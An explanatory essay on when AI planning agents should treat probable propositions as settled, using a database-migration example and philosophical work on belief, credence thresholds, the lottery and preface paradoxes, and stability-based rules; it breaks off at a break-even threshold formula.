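# Credence thresholds and settled premises in planning by AI agents

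## What is a settled premise, and why would an agent use one?

A settled premise is a proposition that an agent treats as if it were certain when making plans. People rely on such premises all the time. A traveller who orders a taxi to the airport assumes that the airport is open, although airports sometimes close at short notice. Philosophers have mostly studied this habit under the name of belief. Computer scientists encounter it when they write planning programs, because a program that allows for every possibility can take so long that its plan comes too late to use.

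Suppose a software agent has to move a database to a new server. Based on the database's name and an old note in the documentation, the agent is 98 percent sure that this is a test copy, which nobody would miss, and not the live database that holds customers' orders. It can migrate the database at once, which takes one hour, or back it up first, which brings the total to three hours whichever database it is. On a test copy, the backup would be a waste of time. On the live database, migrating without a backup would destroy orders, and the whole job would take 500 hours of work.

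An agent that plans from "it is a test copy" compares one hour for migrating at once with three hours for making a backup first, so it migrates at once. If it plans instead from "it is a test copy with probability 0.98", it expects migrating at once to take 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 10.98 hours on average, so it makes the backup. Both agents have the same evidence and the same confidence, but only the second takes the remaining 2 percent into account. Often this doesn't change the plan. If a mistake took up 50 hours instead of 500, migrating at once would take 1.98 hours on average, and both agents would skip the backup. Their plans differ only when a mistake would take up more than 101 hours.

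### The basic terms

The agent's confidence that the database is a test copy is its *credence* in that proposition. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes credences as similar to levels of confidence and represents them by values from 0 to 1. The agent's credence here is 0.98. A *credence threshold* is the credence at or above which an agent treats a proposition as true. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent treats the question as settled and ignores the 2 percent chance that it is wrong when it plans, whereas with a threshold of 0.99 it still takes that chance into account.

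The *stakes* are what the agent loses if a settled premise is false, compared with what it gains by relying on it if it is true. In the example, relying on "it is a test copy" gains two hours if the premise is true and loses 497 hours if it is false. The *horizon* is the number of steps a plan covers. In a longer migration, the agent might copy the tables, switch the applications over and then wipe the old server, and all three steps would depend on what it settled at the start.

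The figure of 10.98 hours came from an *expected utility* calculation. The agent lists an action's possible outcomes, assigns each a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. Under standard decision theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which in the example is the one with the fewest expected hours.

Credences should also change with new evidence. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns q for certain should set its new credence in p to its old credence in p given q (Staffel, *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*). Suppose the agent is 98 percent confident that a database is a test copy, then opens a table and finds an order dated this morning. It would expect to find such an order in 5 percent of test copies and 90 percent of live databases. Its credence that this is a test copy should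 then fall from 0.98 to (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90), or about 0.73. If the agent had set its credence to exactly 1, it would stay at 1 after the same discovery, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. An agent that settles a premise in this literal way can no longer learn about it from evidence, unless it keeps the old 0.98 somewhere or has some other way to reopen the question.

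We might say that the first agent *believes* the database is a test copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence. The simplest account is the *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, which holds that believing something is having a high enough credence in it. Beddor, in *Unsettled Belief*, points out some attractions of the thesis. It needs one state of mind where rival views need two, and it explains why nobody can believe something while being certain that it is false. A common objection is that any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a credence of 0.889 should count as belief if 0.888 does not. Another is that a thousand propositions can each meet the threshold while their conjunction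 falls far below it, as in the lottery paradox.

A more basic difficulty for planning is that an agent can meet the Lockean condition without settling any premise. If 0.95 is enough for belief, the careful agent believes that the database is a test copy but still makes the backup. An agent can accept the Lockean thesis as a claim about what belief is without adopting a credence threshold for planning, which is a rule about when to stop taking the chance of error into account.

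### Why a limited agent settles things

The first agent gave up more than it gained by ignoring the 2 percent, so treating a premise as settled needs a defence. The usual defence starts from the fact that agents have limited memory and computation.

Suppose the migration depends on n yes-or-no questions, such as whether the database is a test copy, whether the new server has enough disk space, and whether some forgotten program still writes to the old tables. A full joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the 2^n possible sets of answers. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the agent must specify 2^n − 1 of them. That is 1,023 numbers for ten questions, 1,048,575 for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. If the agent settles fifteen of twenty questions, it needs only 31 numbers for the remaining five.

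An agent needs fewer probabilities when many of the unknowns are unrelated to one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which unknowns bear directly on which, and a programmer who uses one has to store only the probabilities those links require. Calculating an answer from the network can still be hard. Staffel cites a 1990 result by Cooper that probabilistic inference is NP-hard in general, which means that in the worst case it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Bayesian Networks Specified Using Propositional and Relational Constructs* (Cozman and Maua, 2015) places several inference problems for such networks in classes that range from polynomial, where the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, to exponential.

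Planning adds to the work, because the agent must choose an action for every observation it might later make. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning under partial observation, where the agent never sees the true state of the world directly, is PSPACE-complete even over a limited number of steps. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Few computer scientists expect a fast method that works in all cases.

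Settling premises helps with this because, as Staffel reports, Cooper found that inference gets easier when the reasoner knows the truth values of many of the propositions in the network, and a settled premise lets an agent proceed as though it knew one more. But this is a reason to settle many premises, and it doesn't show which ones to settle. In the migration, accounting for the 2 percent takes one extra multiplication and saves nearly eight hours on average, so limited computing power doesn't justify the first agent's ignoring it.

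The careful agent also settles many things. It takes for granted that the backup will work, that the repair would take 500 hours, and that nobody will cut the power halfway through. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) traces this point to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. In Savage's tables, each combination of an act and a state of the world has one consequence. An agent that listed only consequences it was certain of would have to distinguish so many states of the world that the calculation would become unmanageable. Even a textbook calculation of expected utility therefore has to treat some uncertain consequences as certain, and these are settled premises.

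Ross and Schroeder argue that an agent cannot always work out whether a premise is safe to settle before settling it. That reasoning would normally rest on other uncertain premises, which the agent would have to examine in turn, without end. The agent could stop the regress by considering every relevant possibility once, but settling premises was meant to spare it that task. It must therefore settle some premises by default, without first reasoning about whether to do so.

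The philosopher Richard Holton draws the stronger conclusion that people don't have credences at all, because keeping a credence in everything would require them to store and process far more than believing some things and dismissing others. Weatherson, in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, replies that this attack on credences fails but reveals constraints on a theory of belief. Weisberg (2020), in *Belief in Psyontology*, surveys work in cognitive psychology and concludes that people have both graded and all-or-nothing beliefs, and that neither kind is more fundamental. The question hardly arises for software, since a programmer can have an agent store both a proposition's probability and a flag that marks the proposition as assumed.

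### Accepting, relying and taking as given

The philosopher Michael Bratman described one form of settling a premise as *acceptance in a context*. An agent accepts a proposition when it takes that proposition for granted in deliberating about a particular matter, often for practical reasons, without having to take it for granted elsewhere. Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, stresses that acceptance is voluntary and can go against what one believes. A lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent while believing that the client is guilty. Similarly, the migration agent could accept that every database it touches tonight is live, although it gives this one only a 2 percent chance of being live. No credence threshold would produce that premise, which the agent adopts out of caution.

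Staffel distinguishes acceptance from belief by how much control people have over each. People can decide what to accept, but automatic processes usually regulate what they believe, and people seldom notice which propositions they have taken for granted in framing a problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, doubts that the distinction is needed as often as others use it. He uses the simple supply-and-demand graphs of introductory economics when he thinks about a minimum price for alcohol, but not when he thinks about the minimum wage. He says he believes the graphs in the first case, though some philosophers would say he merely accepts them. In his view, much of what others call acceptance is belief that responds quickly to a change of interests.

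Ross and Schroeder developed their account of belief around the example of Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and will get him to the store on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has an even chance of running past his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train's expected cost is therefore $4.50, so he takes the express. He ignores the chance that the fare has gone up or that somebody will rob him on the way. If he also allowed for a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner would reject his ticket and force him to buy another, his decision table would grow from two columns to four. The expected costs would become $4.5002 for the Broadway train and $3.0003 for the express, and he would still take the express.

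The fussy Renzo acts as he would if the scanner were sure to accept his ticket, but he does not treat that as true, because he included the possibility of rejection throughout his calculation. This is why Ross and Schroeder reject every attempt to reduce belief to credence. Their most extreme example is Quirin, who treats a proposition as true when his credence is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but as merely very probable when his credence is higher. Quirin is odd but possible, so no credence short of certainty guarantees that a reasoner has stopped counting the chance of error. Ross and Schroeder also adopt Fantl and McGrath's objection to the Lockean thesis. Someone who believes a falsehood is wrong, whereas someone with a credence of 0.99 in it can fairly protest that they only called it probable and never took a stand on whether it was true.

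Ross and Schroeder propose that believing a proposition involves a *defeasible disposition* to treat it as true in reasoning. The believer does this automatically, without first weighing the pros and cons, but stops when the bad consequences of a mistake become salient. In their example, a refrigerator holds a tuna sandwich, a peanut butter sandwich and an almond butter sandwich. Sarah's friend Hannah has told her that the almond butter one is on the right. Sarah happily offers it to a guest with no allergies. When the guest is a nephew for whom peanut butter would be fatal, she gives him the tuna, because she can't tell the other two apart by looking. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases.

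Such a disposition should lead to good decisions and keep the effort of thinking low, but these aims conflict. Ross and Schroeder suggest that a set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that it comes from rules or procedures that best balance the two. Because this test applies to the procedure, a single belief can turn out badly and still have been reasonable to form. Someone designing a software agent is in a similar position, since they must choose a rule for settling premises that does well over thousands of tasks, of which this migration is one.

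Weatherson's account is close to theirs. In his view, to believe something is to take it to be settled, which means being willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. He illustrates this with Sully, a baseball fan who knows that the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. Somebody offers Sully a free choice between two bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the same team as in 2004. Sully sees that the second bet can never do worse than the first and might do better, so he takes it. His more anxious friend Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely right, and takes the second bet because it is very likely to pay more. Sully considers only possibilities in which the Red Sox won in 2004, while Mack also allows for some in which they did not.

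Weatherson bases two conditions for belief on this contrast. The believer must be disposed to take the proposition as given in at least one possible decision. And for any question that currently interests the believer, adding "if the proposition is true" must not change their answer. The migration agent that considers the 2 percent fails the second condition, because it answers that it should make a backup when asked what to do, but that it should migrate at once when asked what to do if the database is a test copy. While it is working on that decision, the agent has not settled the matter, and on Weatherson's account it does not believe that the database is a test copy, however close its credence is to 1.

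The two accounts disagree about what happens to a belief when the stakes rise. Ross and Schroeder describe Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. A stranger offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong, and she sensibly refuses. Ross and Schroeder say that she still believes steel is stronger, since she has learned nothing new about it, but that the danger overrides her disposition to rely on that belief. Keeping the belief also saves her the effort of forming it again later. Weatherson finds this incoherent. If Stella still believes that steel is stronger, and knows that in that case she wins a penny and loses nothing, she should conclude that she will win a penny and lose nothing, which makes her refusal hard to explain. He prefers to say that she has temporarily stopped believing that steel is stronger, though he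 admits that this is not very intuitive either.

The argument about Stella matters less for planning than for a theory of belief. On both accounts, a rational agent stops relying on the premise when the stakes are that high and can rely on it again later. The accounts differ on whether what the agent keeps in the meantime should be called a belief.

### Does settling save any work?

Tang (2015), in *Belief and cognitive limitations*, denies that appealing to beliefs solves the problem of limited computation. Tang mainly criticizes Ross and Schroeder, and holds that their account and others like it do not help a finite agent that finds it hard to reason from credences and preferences alone. Tang prefers an approach on which a person can believe something without being disposed to treat it as true. Staffel describes a belief on this approach as a high probability estimate that the reasoner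 has rounded up to 1.

Staffel has examined closely where settling a premise might fail to reduce the work of reasoning. In her example, you have forgotten where a tennis match is being held. You give New York and Boston a credence of 0.48 each and Los Angeles 0.04. The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles. The exact chance of rain at the match is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.772. If you settle that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is easier to compute and close enough for most purposes.

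The easy sum takes some work to set up. You had to decide that Los Angeles was safe to ignore, and using an expected-utility calculation to decide that would have taken the effort you hoped to save. You also had to raise your credences in New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they would again add up to 1. Staffel calls this second step *pseudo-conditionalization*, because it follows the rule for learning from evidence although you have learned nothing. It is trivial with three cities, but in general it is as hard as conditionalization itself, and Cooper's result applies to it. If people had to readjust all their credences this way whenever they settled or reopened a question, the extra work could cancel much of the benefit.

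She solves this by denying that people do it. She thinks they use simpler shortcuts, which means their credences are not always coherent. The tennis match shows that this incoherence can do little harm. If you cross out Los Angeles and leave the other two cities at 0.48, your credences add up to only 0.96, which is incoherent. Yet the answer you get, 0.768, is closer to the exact 0.772 than the coherent answer of 0.8 is. The shortcut did well here by luck, and it would have done worse with a high chance of rain in Los Angeles. Kinney's *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* instead proposes a computationally tractable model in which beliefs do make reasoning with credences simpler.

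Palmira reports an argument by Dinges that credences simplify reasoning just as beliefs do, because someone with a high credence in a proposition is also disposed to treat it as true. Palmira replies that this disposition is not what simplifies reasoning. A lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while believing the client is guilty is disposed to treat the client as guilty, yet her reasoning in court still gets simpler. Palmira's explanation is that she represents the client's innocence as true in that piece of reasoning, which belief, acceptance and even imagination allow but credence does not.

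How much the worry about computation applies to a software agent depends on what the agent has already stored. Staffel notes that the adjustment would be a trivial one-step inference for a reasoner who already had every conditional credence, but that people do not have them all. A migration agent might. If its estimates of disk space and running time already assume a test copy, settling "it is a test copy" leaves it with nothing to recompute. If its unknowns depend on one another in a large network, it may have to do about as much computation as before. The case for settling premises survives Tang's and Staffel's arguments, but only as a claim about particular agents and problems, and somebody has to check it for each.

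### Beliefs that settle nothing

Beddor uses ordinary speech to object to the view that believing something means being disposed to act and reason as if it were certain. In one example, Abby gets into a cab for JFK airport and the driver asks which terminal she wants. She answers that she believes her flight leaves from terminal 7 but is not sure, and takes out her phone to check. Nobody would find this strange, yet if the view were right, Abby would ignore the other terminals and not bother to check. People often say that they believe something and had better check it, and Beddor collects examples from government press briefings, a software forum and a message board for owners of old Chevrolet trucks.

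Defenders of the settling accounts could say that Abby loses her belief halfway through the sentence, when she realizes she might be wrong. But she could have mentioned that possibility first and then said what she believed. Defenders could also say, with Ross and Schroeder, that something overrides her disposition. Beddor replies that high stakes can't be what overrides it, because she has plenty of time and a train runs between the terminals. Beddor argues that the ease of checking can't be either, because Abby could just as easily check whether the airport has closed in the last 20 minutes, and she doesn't even think about that.

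In his book, Weatherson replies to a related argument, and his reply also applies here. A television panellist may say "I think Tranmere will win" about a football tournament only because Tranmere is slightly more likely to win than any other team. No sensible person would plan on Tranmere winning. Weatherson grants that people talk this way, but says he is discussing a different state of mind, one that amounts to knowledge when all goes well. Beddor finds this sort of reply misleading because it gives a familiar word a technical meaning and leaves the question about ordinary belief unanswered.

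Beddor does concede the point that matters for planning, which is that creatures like us have, and perhaps need, some state that settles questions. He holds that this state is knowledge or certainty, not belief. Certainty suits a planner better than knowledge because an agent cannot know a falsehood but can treat one as settled. The first migration agent does this if the database turns out to be live. Beddor also borrows a case from Jessica Brown in which a surgeon rereads the patient's notes before removing a kidney. The nurse explains that the surgeon of course knows which kidney it is, but should check anyway. If the nurse is right, even knowledge does not always settle a question.

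So the objection applies only to calling settled premises beliefs, and an agent can still settle a premise that no one would say it believes. But Abby's cab ride does expose a gap in the explanation of how a reasoner picks which premises to settle. The natural explanation is that she checks the terminal and ignores the state of the airport because she is more confident about the airport. That would require her to have kept track of both credences all along, and Beddor points out that settling questions was supposed to spare her that work.

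## What happens when many probable premises are combined?

A real migration depends on many premises. Suppose the agent also has to copy 50 files to the new server, and its plan works only if all of them are undamaged. Its credence that each file is undamaged is 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, it settles 50 premises, one per file, and plans as if each file were undamaged. But the plan relies on the *conjunction* of these premises, the claim that all 50 files are undamaged, and the agent's credence in that could be as low as 0.50.

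### The limits on a conjunction

A conjunction is false when at least one of its premises is false. To find the highest possible chance of that, add up the premises' separate chances of being false. The sum counts every case in which something is wrong at least once, and it counts a case twice or more if several premises fail together, so it can be too high but never too low. One minus this sum is therefore the least that the conjunction's probability can be. The most it can be is the probability of the least likely premise, because the conjunction is never true without that premise. If the premises have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

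1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

with 0 as the lower limit if the sum in brackets exceeds 1. For 50 premises at 0.99, the limits are 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.50 and 0.99.

The probability that all the premises are true depends on how their failures are related. Suppose the plan uses 50 of the 100 files on the old server, and the agent's credence that each file is sound is 0.99. If the agent knows that exactly one of the 100 files is damaged, but not which one, no two files can be damaged together. The chances of failure therefore add up to 0.50, which leaves a probability of 0.50 that all 50 files are sound. If each file sits on its own disk and the disks fail independently, the probability is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. If all 50 arrived in a single transfer that either worked or damaged every file, it is 0.99. An agent that remembers only its credence in each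 file can't tell which of these probabilities applies to its plan.

*Degradation in Probability Logic* (2014) examines this loss of precision in standard forms of argument, such as the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Exact probabilities for two premises usually give only a range for the conclusion's probability, and Gilio had shown that this range widens as the number of premises grows. If each premise has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true lies between 0.98 and 0.99 for two premises, and between 0.50 and 0.99 for 50.

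Independence helps little when the agent wants to stay near certainty. If the conjunction has to reach 0.95, the agent can combine five premises at 0.99 in the worst case, and still only five if they are independent, because a sixth brings the product down to 0.941. To rely on 50 premises and be sure of reaching 0.95, it needs a credence of 0.999 in each. Similar arithmetic applies when an agent takes many small risks in sequence over a long plan, or divides a fixed total risk among the plan's steps.

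### From premises to conclusions

Planners also draw conclusions from what they have settled. An argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Edgington (1995) begins *The Logic of Uncertainty* with a question that applies here. If you recognize that an argument is valid, and you think its premises are true but aren't sure, how should that limit what you think of the conclusion?

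A proposition's *uncertainty* is its chance of being false. The philosopher Ernest Adams, writing with Levine, states the theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This holds because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, and the chance that at least one premise is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false.

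Suppose an agent concludes that some files will fit on a new disk because they need 400 gigabytes (credence 0.98), the disk has 500 free (0.97) and nobody else will write to it tonight (0.96). The premises' uncertainties add up to 0.09, so the conclusion has a credence of at least 0.91. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, but this conclusion can be more probable than any of its premises, because the files may still fit if somebody else writes a little to the disk.

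Adams and Levine point out that reasoning from two, three or four probable premises, as in textbook exercises, is unlikely to produce a highly improbable conclusion, because that takes many premises. They also prove a partial converse, that when an argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This happens if the premises never fail together and each failure makes the conclusion false. So an agent that knows only its credence in each premise can't improve on Adams's limit without learning something about how the premises depend on one another.

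### The lottery and the preface

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used this arithmetic to construct a paradox. In one version, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent believes any proposition to which it assigns a credence of at least 0.99.

1. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.99, so the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same is true of every other ticket, so the agent believes of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose.
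3. If the agent believes two things, it also believes their conjunction. By repeating this step, it comes to believe that every ticket will lose.
4. The agent is certain that one ticket will win, so it now believes a contradiction.

The conflict depends on three assumptions: the threshold is below 1, the agent's beliefs are closed under conjunction (step 3), and they are consistent. An agent can satisfy any two of these. If it believes only what is certain, closure causes no conflict, but it can treat almost no premise as settled. If it gives up closure, it never concludes that every ticket loses. If it gives up consistency, its beliefs no longer guide it, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

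Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery brings the paradox back. Lin and Kelly (2012) note in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets defeats a threshold of t. For a threshold of 0.999, a little over a thousand tickets are enough. The server with exactly one damaged file among 100 has the same structure, with the damaged file as the winning ticket.

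David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, raises a similar problem to the lottery paradox but doesn't need a guaranteed winner. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each of them, but sensibly admits in the preface that the book must still contain a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the author is 95.1 percent confident that at least one is false. With a threshold of 0.95, the author believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false.

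Many people accept that nobody should flatly believe a given ticket will lose, but it is much harder to accept that the author should stop believing the claims in the book. The preface case is also closer to a planner's situation. An agent that has settled 300 premises with good reason may know from experience that lists of this length usually contain an error, yet have no idea which premise is wrong.

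Pollock, Ryan and Douven have proposed keeping the threshold but adding an exception, so that high credence is enough for belief unless the proposition belongs to a troublesome set, for instance a set of probable propositions that can't all be true. Genin, in *Full & Partial Belief*, reports an example by Korb that defeats all three proposals. It starts with any premise that is probable but not certain, such as that the new server has enough disk space. For each ticket in a large lottery, it adds the claim "either the server lacks space or this ticket loses". Each claim is at least as probable as the ticket's losing, so it passes the threshold. But if the server does have space, the claims together imply that every ticket loses, which is impossible. The premise about disk space therefore belongs to a troublesome set, so the exception forbids the agent to settle it, and the same argument applies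 to every other probable premise that falls short of certainty.

Buchak, whose view Genin also describes, thinks the kind of evidence matters. A bus hits your parked car at night. In one version, you know only that the blue company runs 90 percent of the local buses. In another, two companies run equally many buses, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time saw a blue one. Your credence that a blue bus hit the car is 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak holds that only the witness's report makes it rational to believe this outright. Her view would explain why people are reluctant to believe outright that a particular lottery ticket will lose. It doesn't resolve the case of the book's author, who has checked every claim and so has the right kind of evidence for each. A planner also faces the same chance of error whichever kind of evidence it has.

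### Kyburg: giving up closure

Kyburg concluded that beliefs need not be closed under conjunction. On the server with one damaged file, an agent that follows him and uses a threshold of 0.95 settles that file 1 is sound, that file 2 is sound, and so on up to file 100. It can also settle that files 1 to 5 are all sound, which has a credence of exactly 0.95, but not that files 1 to 6 are all sound, which has a credence of 0.94. Its 100 premises about single files can't all be true, but it never settles a contradiction, because a contradiction has a credence of 0.

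The difficulty arises because a planner uses its premises together. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that store their commitments and use them as assumptions in further planning. Everything in the store must be jointly consistent. In the paper's example, a household robot called Bobby believes that it can buy groceries in the morning and that it can buy cleaning equipment in the afternoon, but its budget covers only one of these. If Bobby checked the two possibilities separately, it would plan to buy both, which it couldn't afford.

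Without closure, the agent must check its credence in each combination of premises that a plan relies on. Adams's theorem lets it do this with little computation. The agent keeps a running total of the premises' uncertainties and stops combining premises when the total passes 0.05. But to do this it must store each premise's chance of being false, which it was supposed to be able to discard once the premise was settled.

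Requiring joint consistency can also go wrong. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, and can afford both only by robbing a bank in between. The logic that van Zee and colleagues develop may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby desperately wants to avoid it.

### Leitgeb: settling only what is stable

Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure and consistency and replaces the simple threshold with a stricter requirement. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a proposition as *stable* for a threshold t, which must be at least one half, if its credence stays above t after the agent learns anything consistent with it. Under Leitgeb's stability rule, the agent believes the logically strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. A stable proposition's credence must also be above t before the agent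 learns anything new, so the conjunction of all the agent's beliefs has a credence above t. If a plan relies on 50 of these beliefs, the credence that all 50 are true is therefore also above t, and it can be close to one half only if t is.

A proposition is stable if its probability would stay above the threshold t even given the worst evidence consistent with it. That evidence rules out every possibility in which the proposition is true except the least probable one, and leaves all the possibilities in which it is false. If t is 0.5, the one remaining possibility in which the proposition is true must be more probable than all those in which it is false combined. If t is 0.8, it must be more than four times as probable.

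Suppose exactly one program still writes to the old database tables, and an agent's credences are 0.6 for the billing program, 0.3 for the reporting program and 0.1 for the mailing program. With an ordinary threshold of 0.8, the agent settles the premise that the mailing program is not responsible, because its credence in that premise is 0.9. Then it learns that somebody switched off the billing program last year. Its credences rise to 0.75 for the reporting program and 0.25 for the mailing program, so it has to take back the premise even though the new evidence did not contradict it. Under Leitgeb's rule with t at 0.8, the agent would not have settled the premise, because the reporting program's 0.3 is less than four times the mailing program's 0.1. If the credences had been 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the agent would have settled the premise and kept it after learning about the billing program,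 with a credence of 0.875.

An agent that is this careful often settles very little. It can't settle that any given lottery ticket will lose, because it might learn that the winner is either that ticket or one other, which would lower its credence to one half. With t at 0.5, the agent can settle that all 50 files on independent disks are sound, because its credence in that is 0.605, which is more than the remaining 0.395. With t at 0.8, it can't. It also can't settle that at most one file is damaged. That claim has a credence of 0.91, but each way for a single file to be damaged has a probability of only 0.006, against 0.089 for two or more damaged files. The strongest stable claim is that at least one file is sound.

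Genin takes another example from Kelly and Lin. A doctor thinks that a patient, Job, will survive exactly one month with probability 1/2, exactly two months with probability 1/4, exactly three with probability 1/8, and so on. She is more than 99.9 percent confident that he will not outlive the year. But for any n, if she believed that he would live at most n months, she might later learn that he had survived at least n months, and her credence would drop to one half. So she can't settle any limit on how long he will live. If she moves a little probability from the third month to the first, she can settle that he will live at most two months. Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

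What an agent may settle also depends on how it divides up the possibilities. An agent that lists all 100 lottery tickets separately can't settle that ticket 1 will lose. An agent with the same credences that distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "some other ticket wins" can, because then no evidence consistent with ticket 1 losing lowers the credence that it loses below 0.99. A programmer who wants to know whether file 7 is safe to copy can therefore get either answer by choosing how the agent represents the other 99 files. The agent has to keep a single division for the whole plan. If it redrew the division for each file in turn, it would eventually settle that all 100 files are sound, which brings back Kyburg's contradiction.

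Mierzewski also finds that the stability rule supports only very weak forms of reasoning by cases. Suppose a premise is true in two possibilities with credences of 0.3 each and false in two others with credences of 0.2 each, and a test will rule out one possibility of each kind. After either result, the premise will have a credence of 0.6, and with t at 0.5 the agent will settle it. The agent can't settle it before the test, because each possibility in which the premise is true has a credence of 0.3, which is less than the combined 0.4 for the possibilities in which it is false. An agent that needs the premise may have to run the test even though it would settle the premise after either result.

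### Lin and Kelly: comparing odds

Lin and Kelly object to fixed thresholds even where no lottery paradox arises. Suppose the credences are instead 0.5 for the billing program and 0.25 for each of the other two, with an ordinary threshold of 0.75. The agent believes that the reporting program isn't responsible (0.75) and that the mailing program isn't responsible (0.75), so by closure it concludes that the billing program is. It then learns for certain that the mailing program isn't responsible. This should support its conclusion, since the probability that the billing program is responsible rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. But the probability that the reporting program isn't responsible falls to the same figure, which is below the threshold, so the agent gives up its conclusion despite the new evidence for it. Setting a higher threshold for some propositions than for others can prevent this,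 but Lin and Kelly show that reasoning by cases then fails. With three or more possibilities, every set of thresholds below 1 leads to one problem or the other.

They propose comparing the possibilities with one another. The agent finds the most likely possibility and rejects any other whose probability is less than a set fraction of that one's, which is one third in their main example. With credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the agent rejects nothing, so it has no conclusion to give up. In a fair lottery, all the tickets are equally likely to win, so the agent settles nothing about which will lose. Job's doctor does better than she did under Leitgeb's rule. Genin calculates that she can settle that Job will live at most ten months if she rejects any possibility less than 1/1,023 as likely as the most likely one.

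This rule works well with conditionalization, because learning that some possibilities are false leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. The agent can record which possibilities are far more plausible than which others, discard the probabilities, and update the record by crossing out whatever it learns is false. It ends up with the same beliefs as if it had updated every probability and applied the rule again. Lin and Kelly call this *tracking*. For three possibilities, the record can take only nineteen forms. The agent can revise what it has settled without going back to its credences, which addresses one of the worries about settling premises from the previous section.

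The agent must accept that evidence consistent with a premise will sometimes unsettle it. Suppose its credences are 0.6 that the billing program is at fault, 0.3 for the reporting program and 0.1 for the mailing program. With a cut-off of one quarter, it rejects the mailing program, which is only a sixth as likely as the billing program. If it then learns that the billing program is not at fault, it has to consider the mailing program again, because that is a third as likely as the reporting program. Lin and Kelly think this is right. In their example, a man called Nogot shows you his car keys, and you conclude that either he or his friend Havit owns a Ford. If you then learn that Nogot was pretending, you lose your main reason for thinking that either does. Lin and Kelly prove that with three or more possibilities, no sensible rule that tracks conditionalization can avoid such reversals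 while limiting the agent to conclusions that follow from its old beliefs and the new evidence.

Applying Lin and Kelly's rule to the preface paradox creates a more serious problem for a planner. Suppose an agent has 300 files on independent disks, each sound with probability 0.99, and treats every combination of sound and damaged files as a separate possibility. The most likely combination is that all 300 are sound, with a probability of 0.049. Any particular combination with one damaged file is 99 times less likely, and combinations with more damage are less likely still. With a cut-off of one third or one quarter, the agent rejects every combination that includes damage and settles that every file is sound, although it is 95 percent confident that at least one is damaged. With a cut-off stricter than one in 99, it still settles that at most one file is damaged, which has a probability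 of about 0.20. The rule keeps the agent's beliefs consistent but doesn't ensure that their conjunction is probable.

If the agent distinguishes only "all 300 are sound" from "at least one is damaged", the same rule leads it to settle that at least one is damaged. So Lin and Kelly's rule, like Leitgeb's, depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. A better rule is unlikely to remove this dependence. In *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, Kelly and Lin prove a series of theorems that count against requiring an agent to accept the same things whichever question it is asking.

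For a planner, the natural question is whether everything the plan needs is true. Because that question has only two answers, Leitgeb's rule with t at 0.8 and Lin and Kelly's rule with a cut-off of one quarter both require a credence above 0.8. The agent would go ahead with the 50 files from a single transfer, where its credence is 0.99, but not with the 50 on independent disks, where it is 0.605. This credence can't be calculated from 50 separate figures of 0.99 alone. The agent must also find out how the files could fail together, or assume the worst and use 0.50.

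## How high should the threshold be?

How confident an agent should be before it settles a premise depends on what it will do with the premise. Skipping a backup on the premise that a database is a test copy puts customers' orders at risk, but using the same premise to label the database in a log risks almost nothing. If the agent knows what it would gain or lose in each case, it can find the threshold with a short calculation.

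### The break-even formula

Suppose the agent can either rely on a premise or choose a safe alternative, such as making the backup. Compared with the safe alternative, relying on the premise gains g if the premise is true and loses l if it is false. An agent with credence c therefore expects to gain c × g − (1 − c) × l on average by relying on it. This is more than zero when

c > l / (g + l)

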